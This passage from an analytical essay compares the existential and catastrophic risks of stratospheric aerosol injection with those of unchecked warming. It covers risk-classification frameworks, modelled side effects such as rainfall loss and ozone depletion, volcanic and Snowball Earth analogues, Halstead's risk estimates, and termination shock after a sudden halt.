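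Under this scheme, the failed programme and the hostile one could look almost identical, with the same winds carrying the droplets and the same harvests failing. They would differ in why nobody stopped them. Avin and colleagues make a similar distinction between a pandemic that starts because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases and one that escapes from a laboratory. A failed SAI programme could result from overconfident scientists, an understaffed agency, or the lack of any international monitoring. With emissions, the main failure is political, because governments with competing ideas of fairness cannot agree on how to share the burden.

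Leaving motive until last is useful because some protections work whatever the cause. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so Avin and colleagues suggest that ways of producing food without photosynthesis deserve more attention than a study of any one threat would indicate. Such food would also help if someone cooled the planet far too much, by mistake or on purpose.

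Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a disaster starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. Each stage has a matching defence, which they call prevention, response and resilience. Apart from natural risks, they sort the origins of a disaster by how many people it takes to cause it and what those people know and want:

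| | Harm not foreseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| Many people | "Latent" risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

The line between few and many is somewhere around 100,000 to a million people. "Latent" here means that many people are doing damage without realising it, as builders once did with asbestos. Other writers, including Tang and Kemp, use the word for a danger that lies dormant until another event triggers it.

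Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a failure to act together on known warming as a commons risk. They also say that continued burning of fossil fuels could be a "latent" risk today, if the climate turns out to be much more sensitive than expected. They don't mention geoengineering, but its place follows from their definitions. An SAI fleet would probably need few enough people to count as a small group, so a catastrophic side effect would be an unseen risk if nobody had thought of it and an accident risk if somebody had. Hostile spraying would be a malicious risk if a small group wanted widespread damage, or a conflict risk if it was part of a war between nations.

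A disaster can then reach a global scale in three ways. It may be large from the start, like an asteroid strike. It may grow enormously in one or two steps, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call leverage, or through many moderate steps, which they call cascading. Warming fits cascading because it builds up gradually. Both kinds of SAI fit leverage because a small organisation would act on the whole planet at once.

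In the final stage, a disaster might kill everyone directly because it is everywhere, because it travels with people as a germ does, or because somebody deliberately sets out to reach every survivor. It might also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment people live in (a habitat risk) or destroying an ability that society needs in the long run (a capability risk). If any of the three climate cases led to extinction, it would most likely do so indirectly.

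The probability of extinction from a given risk is the product of three probabilities:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Halving any of the three halves the overall chance of extinction. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a well-meant programme and a hostile one each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of causing extinction. If well-meaning operators would usually stop in time, g might be 10% for them and 50% for an enemy who kept spraying. The chance of extinction would then be 0.002% for the well-meant programme and 0.01% for the hostile one. Intention therefore matters after the disaster has begun as well as before, though the scheme records it mainly under origins.

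Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give different advice on prevention for each origin:

- For unseen risks, they recommend cautious norms in institutions that do risky work and regular searches for unknown dangers.
- For accidents, they suggest failsafe designs, safety routines and insurance, or giving up an accident-prone technology altogether.
- For commons and conflict risks, countries need institutions that help them cooperate.
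- For malicious risks, the task is to combat extremism.

They add that holding people responsible for the dangers they create encourages care but also gives them a reason to hide those dangers. The operators of an SAI programme would have that reason if their own data began to show a drought.

This is the most useful of the schemes for choosing a remedy, but "accident" poorly describes one way a well-meant programme could fail. In the paper's examples, an early-warning system malfunctions and starts a nuclear war, or an engineered pathogen escapes despite the precautions. SAI could cause a famine even if every aircraft worked perfectly, because the planners had considered the risk and accepted it. Preventing such a famine would require a different decision, with a say for the people at risk, rather than better maintenance.

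The scheme also separates risks that are linked in practice. In *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters*, a comment on the paper, Korhonen says he used to divide catastrophic risks into "consumption risks" and "unilateralist's risks". SAI could turn the first into the second if many countries' failure to cut emissions led one of them to act alone. Guarding only against an accident with the aircraft would not address the failure to cut emissions that led to their use.

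### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), sorts dangerous technologies by why people would use them. He suggests that some future invention might make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments became much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. There are four types of vulnerability:

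- Type-1: mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. Bostrom imagines nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a: powerful actors, such as states, can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war would survive.
- Type-2b: a great many people have incentives to do slightly damaging things that add up to devastation.
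- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and people devastate civilisation by accident when they use it.

Bostrom models Type-2b on emissions, but he had to exaggerate their effect by imagining a world that warms by 15 or 20°C. He adds that warming might threaten civilisation only if geoengineering were also impossible, so geoengineering appears here as a remedy rather than a danger.

Hostile spraying would not be Type-1 at present, because a lone fanatic could not run a programme that requires a large fleet. It could be Type-2a if a state had enough to gain from it.

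A well-meant intervention that goes wrong seems to fit Bostrom's Type-0 category, which he illustrates with an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists predicted an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The planners of an SAI programme could not rule out a similar oversight.

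Bostrom's Type-0 category covers only bad luck, meaning cases where the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating. He imagines that, before the first atomic test, careful calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study could have settled the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Nobody would have wanted the destruction, but Bostrom says this version fits Type-2a because rivalry pushed the leaders into taking the risk.

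A desperate government might be in much the same position. If it launched SAI before the research was finished because other countries would not cut their emissions, any resulting catastrophe would be partly a failure of cooperation, since an agreement on emissions might have prevented it. If every country had studied the plan and agreed to it, mistakenly believing it was safe, better cooperation would not have helped. Only further research or a very cautious start could have revealed the danger in time.

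All four types are also meant for technologies that would very probably devastate civilisation unless the world changed. If SAI had a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, it would not qualify, although most people would consider that a very serious risk.

### One forecast for two different dangers

The *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a forecasting website, goes furthest in treating deliberate and accidental change alike. The series covers possible causes of a global catastrophe. In one question, forecasters were asked for the probability that such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to "either human-made climate change or geoengineering". When 261 people had answered, the median was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 18.5%. With 265 forecasters, the community estimate was 9%, with a range of 2% to 25%.

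These figures are the share of the blame that forecasters would assign to climate change or geoengineering if some catastrophe happened, not the chance that either will cause one. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the series' author, gives the overall chances by 2100 as of September 2023. It puts climate change and geoengineering together at 0.00%, both for a catastrophe and for near extinction. The post defines a catastrophe as a loss of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and near extinction as a catastrophe in which the loss reaches at least 95% within 25 years.

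The two sets of figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred. The post estimates the total chance of a catastrophe from all causes at about 17%, though the entries in its table add up to about 13%. Five to nine per cent of either total is around 1%, while the other estimate rounds to 0.00%. The post gives more weight to forecasters with good records, which may explain much of the gap. Forecasters also have little incentive to be careful on a question that will be settled in 2100, and one joked that the best strategy on the extinction question was to enter the lowest possible number because nobody would be left to mark it wrong.

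Even a reliable combined figure would be little help in deciding whether to deploy SAI. A figure of 9% could mean 9% for warming and nothing for geoengineering, in which case SAI might be worth trying, or 2% for warming and 7% for geoengineering, which would be a strong reason not to deploy it. If SAI reduced one danger and increased the other by the same amount, the total would not change. The figure also does not show whether forecasters were worried about a mistake or an attack.

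The five-year limit is also a problem because it would exclude warming that killed a tenth of humanity over half a century, but include a sudden failure of SAI that killed as many in four years. One good reason for combining the two causes is that termination shock would belong to both, since greenhouse gases would cause the warming and the end of the programme would make it sudden.

### What an intervention adds to the danger

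Tang and Kemp's *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021) drops the idea of giving each danger its own place on a list. They complain that nobody explains how the usual hazards get onto such lists, and that the lists treat hazards as separate when the same weak institutions often lie behind several of them. Lists also neglect how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how small failures can combine into a large one. Tang and Kemp instead examine four ways in which SAI could contribute to a global catastrophe:

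- It could cause enough deaths directly, for example through some unforeseen ecological effect. They know of no mechanism that would do so, but cannot rule one out.
- It could interact with another hazard, by triggering it or making it worse. They think SAI is unlikely to trigger any except a major conflict, but that it could make a nuclear war or an extreme solar storm much more damaging.
- It could add to systemic risk, the danger that modest failures spread through connected systems. A small fall in the yield of a staple crop, for instance, can raise food prices sharply and lead to violence in unstable countries.
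- It could create a latent risk, because a war or other disaster that stopped the flights would also bring back the masked warming. They consider this the greatest concern.

The well-meant failure fits this scheme more naturally than the others. The programme might cool the planet successfully for 40 years and be dangerous throughout, because people would depend on it continuing, even if nobody was careless or malicious. A scheme that begins with the cause of a disaster would include the war that grounded the aircraft but could easily omit the programme that made the war so much worse.

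Emissions also fit the framework. They do direct damage through heat, and Tang and Kemp note that climate hazards made it harder for governments to respond to COVID-19. Hostile spraying fits less well, because none of the four headings covers motive. The framework would describe an attack and a blunder the same way if they did the same damage, although preventing them would take very different measures. Tang and Kemp treat misuse as one of the circumstances that affect the risk. They also point out that a programme's purpose could drift over the decades. Governments might start spraying to protect the whole world and later adjust it to suit their own crops, so a label based on the original intention could become inaccurate while the programme was still running.

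They conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether SAI is a global catastrophic risk, because the answer depends on how much warming it masks and on the state of international politics. A small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk. They fear that the world is more likely to turn to SAI when warming is extreme and governments are divided, which is when it would be most dangerous. They do not claim to know whether SAI would be worse than climate change, since they examined the harm it could add without weighing it against the harm it could prevent. They call heavy reliance on it imprudent for now.

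For prevention, Tang and Kemp would limit the amount of cooling and combine SAI with other methods, so that less depends on it. Trees, for example, would keep absorbing carbon after a solar storm that grounded every aircraft. Both measures would make a failure less severe, whether it began with a mistake, a quarrel or an attack. But governments would have to keep the cooling small for decades, and Tang and Kemp expect pressure to increase it, including from fossil fuel companies that would benefit from slower emissions cuts.

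## How much direct harm geoengineering could do, compared with unchecked warming

A running SAI programme could do direct harm by changing rainfall, thinning the ozone layer or cooling the planet too far. Tang and Kemp knew of no such effect that would cause a global catastrophe, but many of the simulations they reviewed in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* assume careful operators, such as ones who offset only half of the warming. Larger or less careful programmes would do more damage.

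### Rainfall

The Royal Society expects blocking sunlight (SRM) to reduce average global rainfall more than the same cooling from lower greenhouse gas concentrations would, for two reasons. Sunlight evaporates the water that later falls as rain, so dimming it reduces rainfall. Carbon dioxide also has a small drying effect of its own, because it warms the air above the ground, and SRM leaves that effect in place.

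Niemeier and Timmreck (2015), in *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?*, estimated how much a huge SAI programme would reduce rainfall. They assumed that emissions grow throughout the century and that SAI holds the planet's energy balance in 2100 at the level expected for 2020, which means offsetting 5.5 watts per square metre. An earlier comparison of climate models had found that rainfall drops by about 0.035 mm a day for each watt per square metre offset, so the programme would cut rainfall by 0.19 mm a day, or 6.3%. That is more than the warming would have added since pre-industrial times. By the same arithmetic, a programme releasing ten million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, enough for roughly 1°C of cooling, would cut rainfall by a little over 1%.

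Where rain falls matters more than average rainfall. Tang and Kemp report that monsoon regions would probably get less rain under large-scale SRM, although that finding comes from studies of dimmed sunlight in general and may not fully apply to SAI. Another study they cite found that many regions would get too much or too little rain in particular seasons if SAI masked 5°C of warming, though few people propose masking that much.

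The harm also depends on where the spraying happens. According to the Royal Society, models show that spraying only near the equator or in only one hemisphere could cause large changes in tropical rainfall. The main belt of tropical rain tends to move towards the warmer hemisphere, so cooling one hemisphere more than the other pulls rain away from people who depend on it. Several failed monsoons in a row could kill a great many people, but deaths would probably reach the 800 million threshold only if food reserves, trade and aid also failed.

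### Ozone loss and overcooling

Sulphate droplets provide surfaces on which chlorine, much of it from old refrigerants and spray cans, turns into forms that destroy ozone. After Pinatubo, ozone over the poles fell by about 10%. Niemeier and Timmreck cite one simulation in which an SAI programme of four million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year reduced polar ozone by the same amount. Across several other models, programmes of 8 to 12 million tonnes reduced it by only about 5%. The larger programmes did less damage, which shows how much these older results depended on the model. Both studies found slightly more ozone over the tropics.

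Losses of this size would let through more ultraviolet light and cause some extra skin cancers, but would not threaten civilisation. Tang and Kemp warn that a poor choice of particle could deplete far more ozone. Chlorine in the stratosphere is slowly falling, so the same quantity of sulphate should do less harm later in the century.

The world has a margin against overcooling because it is already more than 1°C warmer than before industrialisation. The first degree of cooling would only return the average temperature to its nineteenth-century level. A programme could still overshoot if several governments sprayed without coordinating, as some early game-theory research suggests they might.

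Aerosol spraying could also coincide with a large volcanic eruption. Simulations suggest that the two cooling effects would not simply add up, and Tang and Kemp think severe overcooling is unlikely. Operators would still need to reduce spraying within weeks, and they might have to spray more in the hemisphere opposite the eruption to keep the two hemispheres in balance. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments could agree on such changes fast enough.

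### Why more sulphur brings diminishing returns

Niemeier and Timmreck simulated a wide range of programmes that released sulphur dioxide continuously over the equator, at a height of about 19 km. Each increase bought less cooling than the one before:

| Sulphur dioxide per year (million tonnes) | Reduction in the Earth's energy balance (watts per square metre) | Reduction per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
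| 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 8.5 | 0.04 |

They fitted a curve to the results:

ΔR = −65 × exp[−(2246 / x)^0.23]

Here ΔR is the change in the energy balance in watts per square metre, and x is the mass of sulphur in millions of tonnes a year, which is half the mass of the sulphur dioxide. On this curve, doubling the largest programme in the table would increase its effect by only about 40%. The curve approaches its limit of 65 watts per square metre only as the amount of sulphur becomes infinite, so that limit has no practical meaning.

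This is because the droplets grow too large to cool efficiently. Fresh gas keeps forming tiny particles, which collide with older, larger droplets and stick to them. This happens fastest when very small and very large particles are both present, as they always are during continuous spraying. The droplets also trap some of the heat leaving the Earth, and in the simulations this warming grew in proportion to the sulphur while the cooling did not.

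Offsetting 5.5 watts would take about 90 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. That equals six or seven Pinatubo eruptions a year, or about 85% of the sulphur that people released into the air in 2010. Releasing the gas at 24 km would cut the amount needed to about 60 million tonnes, but would probably require entirely new kinds of aircraft.

Later research has not settled where the limit lies. Some simulations put it far lower, at about 2 watts for continuous spraying at the equator, with the effect shrinking above 40 million tonnes a year. But *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) compared droplets with effective radii of 0.70 and 0.35 thousandths of a millimetre, and the smaller ones made the layer equally opaque with half the sulphur. If engineers could keep the droplets small, they could avoid part of the loss of effectiveness.

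Because stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) has diminishing returns, it could not easily overcool the planet drastically or offset drastic warming.

### Volcanic winters

The best-known volcanic winter followed the eruption of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, in April 1815. Snow fell in New England in June 1816, and harvests failed across much of western Europe. The hunger was terrible but regional and brief, and the world as a whole cooled by only about half a degree.

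Some writers have linked the largest historical eruptions to worldwide disasters. McGraw and Polvani (2025) tested this claim with climate simulations in *Do climate models support claims of volcanic global catastrophes?* The models disagreed widely about how much the eruptions cooled the climate and consistently showed more cooling than tree rings imply. In the simulations that matched the tree rings, rainfall after the eruptions was unexceptional nearly everywhere. This is evidence against the idea that a short burst of sulphur on the scale of the 1815 Tambora eruption would cause a global catastrophe, though a local crop failure can still be deadly where people are poor.

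The eruption of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, may have been up to 100 times larger than Pinatubo. Jason English, an atmospheric scientist, compared two estimates of its effects in his slides *Surprising particle growth after large volcanic eruptions*. One gives 10°C of cooling and effects lasting 20 years, and the other gives 3.5°C and ten years. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to the size of the sulfate droplets. That size is unknown because past super-eruptions left no reliable physical evidence of it, according to State of the Planet (2024), Columbia University's climate news site.

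Even an event at the lower estimate would be a global catastrophe today if it caused ten years of poor harvests for eight billion people, but it would not necessarily cause extinction. Our ancestors survived the Toba eruption without stored grain or greenhouses, although some researchers think it reduced them to a small population.

### Snowball Earth

The most extreme cold in the geological record came during the "Snowball Earth" episodes, when ice covered all or nearly all of the planet. Ice reflects more sunlight than open water, so as ice spreads, the Earth cools and more ice forms. Past a certain point, this feedback spreads the ice to the equator.

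Sulphur may have started one of the Snowball Earth episodes. Macdonald and Wordsworth (2017), in *Initiation of Snowball Earth with volcanic sulfur aerosol emissions*, noted that huge eruptions in what is now northern Canada began at about the same time as the first Snowball of that era, some 717 million years ago. The lava had pushed through sulphur-rich rock near the equator. They calculated that a cooling effect of about 10 watts per square metre could have tipped a planet with roughly today's temperature into a Snowball, and that a colder planet would have needed less. Eruptions releasing 500 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year could have produced that 10-watt effect.

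A simple estimate suggests that the tropical sea surface could have reached freezing point in about three years, but in models that include deep-ocean circulation, the planet takes decades to several centuries to freeze from present-day conditions. Other vast eruptions did not produce Snowball glaciations, and the Siberian eruptions of about 250 million years ago seem to have led to warming and mass extinction instead. *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets* (2026) notes that scientists have proposed many mechanisms for how these glaciations began but have not identified a primary cause.

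The Sun was also about 5% fainter then. In *Thermodynamic Analysis of Snowball Earth Hysteresis Experiment* (2009), a simulated Earth that started from the present climate froze over only when sunlight fell about 7% below today's level. Averaged over the globe, and excluding the 30% of sunlight that the Earth reflects, this is a loss of about 17 watts per square metre. That is twice the effect of the largest programme in the table, and about 15 times that of a programme for 1°C of cooling.

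Plants and carbon dioxide provide further protection. *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026) found that under today's sunlight a Snowball could occur only if the continents were bare granite and carbon dioxide was 100 parts per million or less, less than a quarter of its present concentration.

Older and simpler models suggested a greater risk of global freezing. *Tracing the Snowball bifurcation of aquaplanets through time reveals a fundamental shift* (2023) notes that two early modellers, Budyko and Sellers, thought that even a small drop in sunlight might be enough to cause it. It adds that a frozen Earth would be stable under today's sunlight and atmosphere. A Snowball would be an existential catastrophe because stopping the spraying would not thaw the planet. But SAI on any scale that its supporters propose would be far too weak to cause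 one, and a programme large enough to do so would ruin harvests long before the tropics froze.

### The runaway greenhouse

The worst possibility from warming is a runaway greenhouse, which scientists think happened on Venus. Climate scientist James Hansen wrote in 2009 that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands, would certainly cause one. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) concluded in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that carbon dioxide very probably cannot.

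Whether warming could run away until the oceans boil depends on how much heat a planet can lose. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and emits the same amount as heat. A very hot, steamy atmosphere can emit only about 300 watts per square metre, however warm the surface becomes. If a planet absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps warming until the surface reaches roughly 1,100°C, by which time the oceans have boiled away. Adding carbon dioxide makes the surface warmer, but it does not raise the amount of heat that must escape, so it does not bring the planet to the limit.

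The Earth would have to absorb much more sunlight to enter a runaway greenhouse. Using a slightly lower limit of 285 watts per square metre, Goldblatt and Watson calculate that the share of sunlight it reflects would have to fall from 30% to 16%. Removing every low cloud on the planet would produce only a little over half of that change. SAI reduces the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so a running programme would move the planet further from a runaway greenhouse.

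Goldblatt and Watson were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", a stable but far hotter climate in which water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere. An earlier calculation suggested this would take more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, over 20 times today's level and probably more than all conventional fossil fuels could supply. Other greenhouse gases or changes in cloud cover might lower the threshold. They also said that scientists poorly understand clouds and humidity in very hot atmospheres, so they would not completely rule out even the runaway case.

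### Halstead's comparison

In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, Halstead (2018) compared the danger of warming with that of SAI, on the controversial assumption that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. He put the environmental existential risk of climate change somewhere between less than 1% and 3.5%, and argued that SAI could eliminate it. But SAI would also create new risks of conflict between states, which he considered very hard to quantify. He therefore called the decision about research one of "deep uncertainty", and made a tentative case for studying governance and security first.

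An estimate like this needs two ingredients, the chance of extreme warming and the chance that such warming would end civilisation for good. The upper figure appears to owe much to the economist Martin Weitzman, whose work left a substantial chance of very high climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration in parts per million, then the eventual warming is roughly:

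Warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

At 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a climate sensitivity of 3°C gives about 4°C of warming. Reaching 10°C would require a sensitivity of about 7.6°C. When Goldblatt and Watson were writing, the usual range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. Some model experiments had produced values above 10°C, but Goldblatt and Watson thought these were inconsistent with past climates. In 2021 the UN's climate science panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave 2 to 5°C as very likely. Values above 5°C remain possible, but 7.6°C now looks far less plausible, because the geological record, recent temperatures and the models would all have to be misleading in the same direction.

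Even 10°C of warming might not be an existential catastrophe. It could make large parts of the tropics unlivable and kill enormous numbers of people, but it would probably arrive over centuries, and some regions would remain habitable. If there were a 3.5% chance of such warming, and a 10% chance that it would permanently end civilisation if it happened, the existential risk would be 0.35%.

Halstead (2023) later revised his view of the danger, arguing in *Climate Change & Longtermism* that emissions are likely to be lower than people once feared and that climate sensitivity is better understood. The chance of more than 6°C of warming on current policies once seemed to be above 10% but now seems well below 1%. He expects about 2.7°C, slightly less than the 3.1°C peak cited by the Royal Society. After building several models, he struggled to get the risk of extinction from the direct effects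 of warming above 1 in 100,000.

This greatly weakens the original case for SAI. A programme that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential war would still greatly reduce total existential risk if it removed a 1% risk from warming, but it would increase the total if the risk it removed were only 1 in 100,000. SAI might also prevent some wars that warming would otherwise cause, but Halstead's best guess for the existential risk from all such indirect effects of warming is also about 1 in 100,000.

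Whether SAI could eliminate the environmental risk also depends on how much warming it can offset. At 700 parts per million, carbon dioxide traps about 4.9 extra watts per square metre. Niemeier and Timmreck's curve implies that an enormous SAI programme could cancel all of this. If SAI can offset at most 2 watts per square metre, it could cancel only about two-fifths, and much of the danger would remain.

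### Whether volcanoes are a good guide

SAI might also have effects nobody has predicted. In a forum discussion of the 2018 paper, *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, Halstead plays this risk down because volcanoes have put sulphur into the stratosphere many times without setting off a catastrophic spiral. Sulphur from factories and power stations has also been cooling the planet for decades. He adds that the uncertainty in the models also applies to carbon dioxide, which could have unexpected effects of its own. SAI would reduce the risk of any that heat triggers. If unexpected effects of SAI appeared, people could adjust the spraying and see a response within weeks.

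A commenter replied that doubting the models means doubting whether volcanoes are a good guide. Tang and Kemp give specific reasons for that doubt, arguing that SAI would last far longer than an eruption, might use different particles, and would act on ecosystems that warming had already pushed into unfamiliar conditions. Niemeier and Timmreck's results support them on one point, since droplets grow differently under continuous spraying than after an eruption. Industrial pollution is a better guide to duration, but it stays in the lower atmosphere.

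Halstead's point about control is also too optimistic. Operators could see the droplets quickly, but the Royal Society says it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures with confidence, especially in a particular region, because the climate varies naturally. Tang and Kemp point out that starting slowly and stopping at the first sign of trouble requires very good government.

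Models may miss tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly, in forecasts of warming as well as of geoengineering. Halstead's 2023 report describes models in which clouds break up once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming that would already have occurred. He thinks this could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people, though he finds it hard to see emissions raising carbon dioxide to that level. In models, 4°C of warming brings a 1–5% chance that a major Atlantic current collapses, which would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, and he suspects the true chance is higher. The concern that SAI might disrupt the monsoon has to be weighed against this risk.

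Very small probabilities are also hard to trust because the models behind them may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that scientists have badly misunderstood how the climate responds to extreme heat, and a 1% chance of extinction if they have. That alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, as much as Halstead's whole estimate for direct effects. The same reasoning applies to SAI, which has been studied much less.

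*Existential Change* rejects judging warming by its direct impacts and argues that researchers should study whole scenarios, including societies already weakened by inequality and mistrust. Its argument is a good reason to expect more deaths from a given amount of warming, but it is not yet evidence that warming would cause human extinction, which would require the damage to reach every surviving group of people.

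Halstead makes a good case that no known physical process would let either ordinary warming or a running SAI programme kill everyone. Tang and Kemp allow for an unforeseen one, but give no reason to think it likely. Severe damage from either is much more realistic, and how the two compare depends mostly on the size of the programme. A small, evenly spread programme would probably do less direct harm than the warming it prevented, but one that had to mask 5°C of warming could badly disrupt rainfall and might not be physically achievable.

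## What happens if artificial cooling suddenly stops

Termination shock is the rapid return of masked warming after SRM stops, a separate danger from any harm SRM does while it is running. According to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018), it can happen only if the programme is producing a lot of cooling, stops suddenly, and stays off for many months or longer.

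### How the warming returns

If governments use SAI to hold the temperature steady while emissions continue, carbon dioxide builds up, so they have to spray more sulphur each year. The warming masked by the sulphur keeps growing, but nobody feels it while the spraying continues.

If the flights stop, the mass of droplets in the stratosphere falls roughly exponentially:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass when the flights stop, t is the time since then, and τ is about one year. About 92% of the droplets remain after a month, half after a little over eight months, and 5% after three years.

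The oceans warm slowly, which further delays the rise in temperature. When modellers abruptly change the planet's energy balance, about 7% of the eventual warming appears within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. Parker and Irvine conclude that restarting the cooling within a few months would prevent any appreciable rise. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a study in which a one-year break reduced a large programme's cooling by only 20%, and the cooling soon recovered. Marine cloud brightening would allow less time to restart, since the salt falls out of the air within days, but substantial warming would still take weeks.

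A permanent stop would be much worse. Land would warm faster than the sea, disrupting regional rainfall. To stay in a suitable habitat, species would have to move, on average, almost three times as fast as under moderate warming, according to another study that SRM360 cites.

### Thin and thick programmes

Researchers have not agreed on how fast warming must be to count as a shock. In the two standard scenarios that Parker and Irvine compare, warming peaks at about 0.2°C per decade with deep emissions cuts and about 0.5°C per decade with very high emissions. They suggest a threshold of a few tenths of a degree per decade, which Tang and Kemp interpret as 0.3°C. Since about half of the masked warming returns in the first decade, stopping a programme that masks about 0.6°C would reach that threshold. Parker and Irvine's worked example uses a stricter limit of 0.2°C per decade, which corresponds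 to 0.4°C of masked warming.

The same rule gives rough figures for programmes of other sizes:

| Masked warming | Extra warming in the first decade after a sudden stop | Time to phase out at 0.2°C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.05°C | 5 years |
| 0.6°C | 0.3°C | 30 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 3°C | 1.5°C | 150 years |

Any warming from new emissions would add to this. The rule may also be too optimistic, because in the scenario SRM360 illustrates, temperatures rebound towards their unmasked level over about a decade.

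Operators could stop a thin SRM programme overnight if they discovered a serious side effect, despite the claim sometimes made that nobody could stop SRM once it had started. They could safely end a thick programme only by flying for many more decades while they reduced the dose. Phasing out a programme that masked 3°C of warming would take 150 years of orderly government after everyone had agreed to stop, unless carbon removal shortened the phase-out.

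### The double catastrophe

Governments would have a strong incentive to keep a thick programme going. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, therefore consider what would happen if they lost the ability to do so. Their scenario has four steps:

1. Governments start SAI to limit warming, and emissions continue behind it.
2. A nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster kills much of the world's population and ends the flights.
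3. The droplets fall out, and temperatures rise by around 2°C per decade, about ten times the recent rate.
4. The survivors face this warming without the trade, science and government that would have helped them adapt.

The first disaster would have to be enormous to stop the cooling if many countries could run the programme. Baum and colleagues think that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because major industrial countries such as the United States kept their technology. A programme run by one small country would be much easier to stop, but the rest of the world would still be intact and could take over the spraying, if only to phase it out gradually.

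Baum and colleagues imagine a pandemic whose survivors live in isolated farming regions. Fertiliser and fuel run out and harvests shrink, but people have farmed by hand for most of the history of agriculture, so these communities could probably manage. Rapid warming after the cooling stopped would make this much harder. A few days of extreme heat at the wrong moment can ruin a crop, and because the climate would keep changing, farmers might not know what to plant or have the right seeds. Baum and colleagues say they cannot rule out human extinction, though they call the discussion exploratory.

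The case that a sudden stop would cause mass starvation is stronger than the case that it would cause extinction. A region that warmed by 2°C would often have a climate like that of a place a few hundred kilometres nearer the equator, where suitable crops already grow. Without trade, those crops would be hard to obtain, and the hottest regions would have no hotter place to take crops from. But survivors in cool places might even benefit from a longer growing season.

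### What could stop the flights

Nuclear war is the most serious trigger because it could destroy aircraft, airfields and electronics in many countries at once. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp add that the surviving governments would be preoccupied with food and disaster relief, and might not trust one another enough to restart the programme. Smoke from burning cities could also block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". The smoke and the sulphate would cool the planet together at first, but the masked warming would return as they cleared. Tang and Kemp call this "global frost followed by global furnace". Nobody had modelled the combination when they wrote. If the smoke outlasted the sulphate, it would delay the warming and give survivors more time to restart the programme, though they would be in a desperate state.

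A pandemic would not damage the aircraft, but it could deprive the programme of crews, money and political attention. Tang and Kemp consider a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, and note that governments' response even to COVID-19 was fragmented.

Extreme space weather could also disable equipment worldwide. A solar storm as large as the Carrington Event of 1859, the usual benchmark, could cut power over wide areas for months, possibly years. It could damage satellites and aircraft electronics, and radiation would limit how long crews could fly, especially at high altitudes and near the poles, where some SAI aircraft would operate. Some particles would arrive within minutes and the main eruption in less than a day, so operators would have little time to prepare.

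Tang and Kemp think that such a storm would make termination shock highly likely if the aerosol layer were thick enough. This seems too strong, since they also say that nobody had studied how a storm would affect SAI. The radiation would subside within days, but the danger would come from a long failure of power, navigation and supply networks. A country that repaired a few airfields and aircraft within the first year could still prevent much of the warming.

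In *Security of solar radiation management geoengineering*, Lockley (2019) examines deliberate attacks and regards protests and minor cyberattacks as almost inevitable but manageable. Most terrorists would have little reason to choose SAI over easier targets, because they usually claim to act for a group of people who would also suffer from termination shock. The risk would rise if a population believed, rightly or wrongly, that the programme had reduced its rainfall. A state could attack openly only if it was very powerful or desperate. Lockley thinks states would be more likely to attack in secret, using widely available weapons so that nobody could trace the attack.

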